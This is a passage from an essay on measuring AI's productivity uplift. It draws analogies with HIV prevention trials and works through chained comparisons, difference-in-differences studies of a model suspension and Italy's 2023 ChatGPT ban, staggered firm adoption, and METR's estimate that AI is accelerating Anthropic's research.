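| Established pill | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 (0.96 to 2.74) |
| Estimate with no drug | | | 2.41 (1.82 to 3.19) |

The established pill cut infections by 86% in the PROUD trial. Here, the infection rate in the group assigned to it was only 30% below the estimated rate with no drug, and even that difference could be due to chance. Bekker, Das and colleagues report in *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir or Daily F/TAF for HIV Prevention in Cisgender Women* that most participants were not taking their pills regularly. The constancy assumption had failed badly. A trial comparing only the two pills would have found broadly similar infection rates and given no sign that neither was protecting these women much.

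The estimate has its own weaknesses. *Study design approaches for future active-controlled HIV prevention trials* notes that infection rates may change between screening and follow-up, and that people who come for screening may differ from those who enrol. Parienti (2025), in *Background HIV Incidence in PURPOSE 1 and 2 PrEP Trials*, reports that participants who rarely took their pills caught HIV at about the estimated rate or slightly above it. This offers some reassurance, although people who skip pills may also face different risks.

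For lenacapavir these weaknesses hardly matter. At the estimated rate, roughly 46 people in its group would have caught HIV, and even if the true rate were half that, 23 would have. Lenacapavir also did better than the established pill in a direct randomised comparison. *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* reports two infections in the lenacapavir group after the main analysis, one in someone who had stopped the injections.

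An AI researcher could similarly estimate how long a task would take without AI, perhaps from recent records at the same company. If the estimate is 20 hours and the task takes 2 with AI, then AI saves time even if the estimate is twice the true figure. If the estimate is 10 hours and the task takes 9 with AI, a small error could reverse the result. HIV researchers can find evidence of what happened without the drug in the blood of recently infected people, but a task finished with AI leaves no evidence of how long it would have taken without it.

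### Multiplying one comparison by the next

Researchers who can't compare the newest AI with no AI can try to do it in two steps. Suppose an earlier trial found that people work 1.3 times as fast with an old model as with no AI, and a new trial finds that they work 1.8 times as fast with a new model as with the old one. Work that took 10 hours by hand took 7.7 hours with the old model and takes 4.3 with the new one, so the total speed-up is

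1.3 × 1.8 = 2.34

The uncertainty grows with each step. On the log scale, speed-ups add together instead of multiplying. If the standard errors are 0.10 for the first comparison and 0.20 for the second (both invented), the combined standard error is

√(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.22

The log of 2.34 is 0.85, so the 95% interval on the log scale is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.22, which converts back to a speed-up of about 1.5 to 3.6. After four more comparisons with a standard error of 0.20 each, the interval would run from the central estimate divided by 2.5 to the central estimate multiplied by 2.5.

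That is still too optimistic, because it counts only chance differences between participants within each trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated what repeats of METR's first trial might find if AI trials differed from one another as much as trials in medicine and economics do. Even with the same AI, the results ranged from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. If each comparison in the two-step example varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the interval would widen to 0.9–6.0, which includes no speed-up.

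Consistent errors are worse because they don't cancel out. If every comparison overstates the new model's advantage by 10%, five in a row overstate the total advantage by 61%. Medicine has the reverse problem, which *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, calls bio-creep. Each new drug can be slightly worse than the last and still pass its non-inferiority trial. If each keeps 80% of the previous drug's effect, the third replacement has about half the original effect.

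The two-step figure can also be meaningless even if both trials are perfect. Suppose a developer has two jobs:

| | No AI | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Updating documentation | 6 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Both | 12 hours | 9 hours | 5 hours |

If the first trial covers only tests, it finds a speed-up of 2, and if the second covers only documentation, it finds 3. Multiplying these gives 6, but the true speed-up is 2 for tests, 3 for documentation and 2.4 for both together. Multiplying works if both trials cover both jobs, since 12/9 × 9/5 = 12/5, or 2.4. But people change their mix of jobs when AI improves, as in METR's example of the engineer who started writing more pull requests.

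Combining results from different groups of people causes the same error. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour with AI, while the most skilled gained nothing. If a later trial found that a new assistant made the most skilled agents 1.8 times as fast as the old one did, multiplying 1.36 by 1.8 would give a figure that applies to neither group.

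Working habits can change between the trials too. Someone used to giving a new agent a whole project may do the same with an old model that can only handle small pieces, and blame the old model when it fails. The new agent's advantage would then look larger than it was for people who had learned to work with the old model.

### Repeating the comparison every few months

Some researchers propose running these comparisons every few months. They would choose about 50 tasks that each take roughly an hour with AI, and have engineers do them with the newest model and the previous one. They estimate a cost of around $10,000 for each new model, which would pay for two engineers per task at $100 an hour.

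A panel with that budget could detect large jumps between models. If engineers' times vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and a different pair does each task, a measured speed-up of 1.8 would have an interval from about 1.5 to 2.2. A measured speed-up of 1.1 would have an interval from about 0.9 to 1.3, so the panel could miss steady progress in small steps. Using the same few engineers for every task would be cheaper to organise but less precise, because differences between them would not average out.

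Choosing tasks is a harder problem. Panels need tasks that researchers can grade clearly, and AI companies have a strong incentive to train their models on that kind of work. The measured gains would therefore probably be larger than those in ordinary jobs. Companies might even train on the panel's own tasks if the organisers published them, so the organisers should keep the tasks private and replace some each time.

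Evaluators should keep each model in the panel for several rounds so that they can check chained comparisons against direct ones. If the second model is 1.5 times as fast as the first, and the third is 1.4 times as fast as the second, multiplying implies that the third is 2.1 times as fast as the first, but a direct comparison might show 1.7. If the gap is too large to be chance, the tasks, the engineers or their habits have changed, and evaluators should find out which before extending the chain.

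It would also be useful to have each model do the tasks alone. If a model does as well without the engineer, a comparison of engineers using different models provides little evidence about human productivity on those tasks, and the panel needs harder tasks.

To compare the panel's results with work done without AI, the organisers would also have to pay some engineers to do the same tasks by hand. A task that takes an hour with AI might take 20 hours without it, so all 50 tasks would cost about $100,000. Choosing 10 at random would cut that to $20,000. The resulting estimate of uplift could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 either way, which is precise enough to tell a twofold uplift from a tenfold one.

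## Bans, suspensions and staggered adoption as natural experiments

Governments sometimes block access to an AI system without its users' consent. Economists call such an event a natural experiment if it changes who has AI for reasons unrelated to how those people work. Nobody has to sign up, so the data can include developers who would have turned down METR's trial and tasks that participants would have held back from it. But researchers can't choose which system is blocked, how long the block lasts or what data is recorded during it.

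### Subtracting one change from another

Researchers usually analyse these events with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a country blocks an AI tool and its neighbour doesn't:

| Pull requests per developer | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that blocks the tool | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Neighbour | 24 | 23 | −1 |

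Looking only at the first country would put the cost of the block at 3 pull requests a month. Comparing the two countries after the block would put it at 6. Difference-in-differences gives

(17 − 20) − (23 − 24) = −2

The neighbour's fall of 1, perhaps due to a holiday in both countries, stands in for what would have happened in the first country without the block. The two groups can start at different levels but need parallel trends, meaning that without the block both would have changed by the same amount. If the first country also had an extra holiday that month, which reduced its developers' output by 1 pull request each, the block itself caused a fall of only 1.

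Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months. They can also run a placebo test, in which they apply the method to an earlier date, when there was no block, and see whether it still finds an effect. Neither check would reveal a holiday in the same month as the block. The estimate also depends on whether the change is measured in pull requests or as a percentage. The neighbour's output fell by 4.2%, and the same percentage fall would have left the first country at 19.2 pull requests instead of 19, so the block would have reduced output by 2.2 pull requests.

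### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later a US export control directive cut off every customer, and access didn't return until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the gap to test whether the model had helped developers finish more work.

Some developers' public pull request descriptions include a line from Claude Code crediting the model it used. Hua found 297 developers whose descriptions named Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers whose descriptions named the older Opus 4.8 during the study period and never named Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests added to the project's code within seven days.

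| 2026 | Share of the 297 developers' Claude-labelled pull requests that named Fable 5 | Merge rate for all their pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June, before release | None | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June, available | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June, suspended | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July, available again | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The merge rate fell from 94.6% to 91.8% when Fable 5 was suspended, but it fell again after the model came back, so losing access may not explain the first fall. Hua's main analysis covers the Claude-labelled pull requests. It compares the suspension with the periods of access before and after it, subtracts the control group's changes, and averages the two results. Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

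As a placebo test, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, since nobody had Fable 5 in either period. The difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That could be chance, but it is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure, so the study provides little evidence about small gains.

Use of Fable 5 was on average 54 percentage points higher when it was available. Dividing the difference in merge rate by that gap gives a complier effect of 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model (−2.6 to +8.0). Hua's figures also imply that the merge rate was about 0.7 points higher before the suspension, and about 2.2 points higher after it, than during the suspension. If Fable 5 caused these differences, the first should be larger, because developers used the model three times as much before the suspension as after it. Both estimates are too imprecise to show whether it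 did.

### Why the merge rate could hardly move

About 92% of pull requests were already being merged, so even a perfect model could have raised that share by only about 8 percentage points. Hua therefore also looked at the share merged within an hour, which started at about 75%, and found no change (0.0, −5.8 to +5.8).

A bigger problem is that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore usually means that the developer was satisfied, not that a colleague checked the code or that the code worked.

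The merge rate also doesn't measure how long the work takes. If Fable 5 halved the attention a developer had to give each pull request, she could merge the same share in less time. METR's pilot found people 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, an older model than the one Hua's developers fell back on. That speedup and Hua's merge-rate result could easily both be correct. Hua did find that the 297 developers opened about as many pull requests a day during the suspension (5.0) as before the release (4.8) or after access returned (5.2), but had no reliable control group for that comparison.

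Developers also had the new model for only three days. They had barely begun to learn which larger jobs they could hand to it, so we can't infer from its loss what happens when people lose a tool after months of practice. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers use no more than half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and many people stayed with Opus 4.8.

The data are also sparse. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened any with a Claude label, and only about 7% of the group's pull requests had one. Some developers may have moved their hardest work to another company's agent, which the data wouldn't show. When Hua included unlabelled pull requests, the estimate fell to 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), though Fable 5 was used for only a small share of that work.

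Hua's second analysis is more precise. It followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). These developers chose when to switch, and they had already merged about 95% of their pull requests before the upgrades. I find the study convincing on the narrow point that a better model did not get many more pull requests merged, but its title claims more. The study also compares one capable model with another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

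### Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. Studies of the ban are now dated because they concern a chatbot in its first months of public use, but they show what can go wrong with the method.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. The study covered over 36,000 users. Overall output showed no clear change. They classed users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later as less experienced. After the ban, these users' chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Users with older accounts closed slightly fewer issues (reported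 bugs and requests). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took time to fix, or had distracted them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, instead estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), also described productivity as recovering quickly after the ban, which implies an initial fall. Researchers studying the same event disagree on whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt, depending on whom they count and how they define output. GitHub Copilot stayed available throughout, so none of them measured work without AI.

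Many Italians also got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. Use of bridges to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped within days too. Like hidden AI use in a control group, these workarounds usually shrink the measured effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore call their estimates a lower bound. This holds if the people who evade a ban resemble those who obey it, but they may not. Suppose half of ChatGPT's users gain 2 tasks a week from it and the other half lose 1. If everyone who gains buys a VPN, the ban affects only the people ChatGPT was slowing down. Their output rises, and the tool looks harmful even though it helps on average. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on who used a VPN, so they couldn't test this directly.

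Bonabi and colleagues limited one analysis to the first week, before many people had found ways around the ban. But that week also included the disruption of losing a familiar tool, and it ran up to Easter. If Italians cut back on work for the holiday earlier than Austrians do, the two countries' trends aren't parallel. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a placebo test on the week before Easter in 2022 and found no similar pattern, which makes the holiday an unlikely explanation for their result.

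### Firms that adopt at different times

Bans are rare, but many firms are adopting AI, and they start at different times. Researchers can compare firms that have adopted a tool with firms that haven't yet. This resembles a stepped-wedge trial, except that the order of adoption isn't randomized.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) did this with records from 718 firms and about 700,000 workers, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams.

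| Effect of a firm adopting | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three gains from agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the gain in commits was. Firms did not clearly finish more work. The number of completed items in their task trackers rose only slightly, and for agents Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items weren't getting bigger, judging by how long a statistical model predicted each would take. The extra code seems to have piled up at review, where colleagues took longer, left more comments and sent more of it back.

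Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a wider gap between commits and releases among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched adopters with similar developers and followed both over time. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

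Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose finished software needs coding (C) and human work such as review (H), and both matter equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C rises from 1 to 2.8, a gain of 180%, while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26%. At the same company, a trial that timed individual coding tasks could therefore find a very large uplift while a trial that counted releases found a modest one.

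### Why early adopters may differ

These estimates also need parallel trends. A firm that has just raised money may hire engineers and buy AI in the same quarter, and its output would have grown even without the AI. Chen and Stratton reply that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm spends on legal approval, security checks and pilots, which plausibly has little to do with its growth. I am only partly persuaded, because young, fast-growing firms probably have less legal review to get through.

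The problem is worse for individuals. A developer may subscribe to a coding agent because she is about to start a big project. If the project alone would have raised her commits from 10 to 15 a week, and with the agent they rise to 24, comparing her with a developer who stays at 10 gives a gain of 140%, though the agent added only 60%. Matching developers on past activity doesn't account for their plans. This may be one reason Demirer and colleagues found much larger effects than Chen and Stratton did. Another is that a firm's average includes engineers who never use the tool their employer bought.

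Even with parallel trends, the standard regression can go wrong when AI's effect grows with practice, just as in stepped-wedge trials. Suppose AI adds 2 tasks a week per person in a firm's first month and 6 in its second:

| Tasks a week per person | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in month 2 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Firm B, adopts in month 3 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Firm C, doesn't adopt | 20 | 20 | 20 |

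Comparing firm B with firm A in month 3 gives (22 − 20) − (26 − 22) = −2, as if AI had made firm B slower.

Newer estimators avoid this error by comparing adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet. Comparing firm B with firm C gives the correct estimate of 2, and comparing firm A with firm C gives 2 in month 2 and 6 in month 3. Researchers then average these effects with weights they choose openly. In one version, stacked difference-in-differences, they build a dataset for each adoption date from that date's adopters and suitable firms that hadn't adopted, then analyse the datasets together. Acharya, Shao and Xu used this method in *AI and Productivity* to estimate that firms patented more after adopting AI.

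These estimators don't help if firm A would have grown faster anyway. They also need a firm C that still has no AI, and a software company without AI in 2026 was probably unusual in other ways. Researchers using the newest data therefore run short of good comparison firms, just as trials run short of volunteers.

### A trend that bends

If no comparison group is left, researchers can compare an organisation with its own past. They extend the earlier trend, treat it as what would have happened without the change, and measure how far actual results depart from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applied this reasoning to an AI company's own research.

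According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the estimate, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They relied on Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that tracks models' capabilities across many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

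That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on which models are included. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made before Anthropic's recent unreleased models entered the data, was about 1.7. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI tests for acceleration with four versions of its data, and one of them addresses this problem by filling in steady progress between record-setting models.

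We can't tell from a bend in the trend what caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while accepting that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If progress has doubled, that guess implies that AI added about 80% of the old pace, and that progress would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI added about a third of the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

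Nostalgebraist proposes a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and could be the result of the same improvement in training, arriving late. OpenAI's earlier acceleration is rather like a failed placebo test, because it shows that a company's progress can double in speed without much help from AI, although it doesn't show that this happened at Anthropic.

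A doubling of progress could require researchers' labour to become much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling implies better algorithms are arriving 2 to 3 times as fast, since computing power drives the rest of progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. The range would be about 3 to 5 if labour had twice the weight of computing power, and 8 to 27 if it had half the weight. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally, but METR's first trial is a reason not to treat such reports as confirmation.

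The public can't check the most important step, crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for doing so are among the redacted parts. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator who saw it might not arrive at 80%.

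Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company is above or below 2, and outsiders can't see the evidence on whether AI is the cause.
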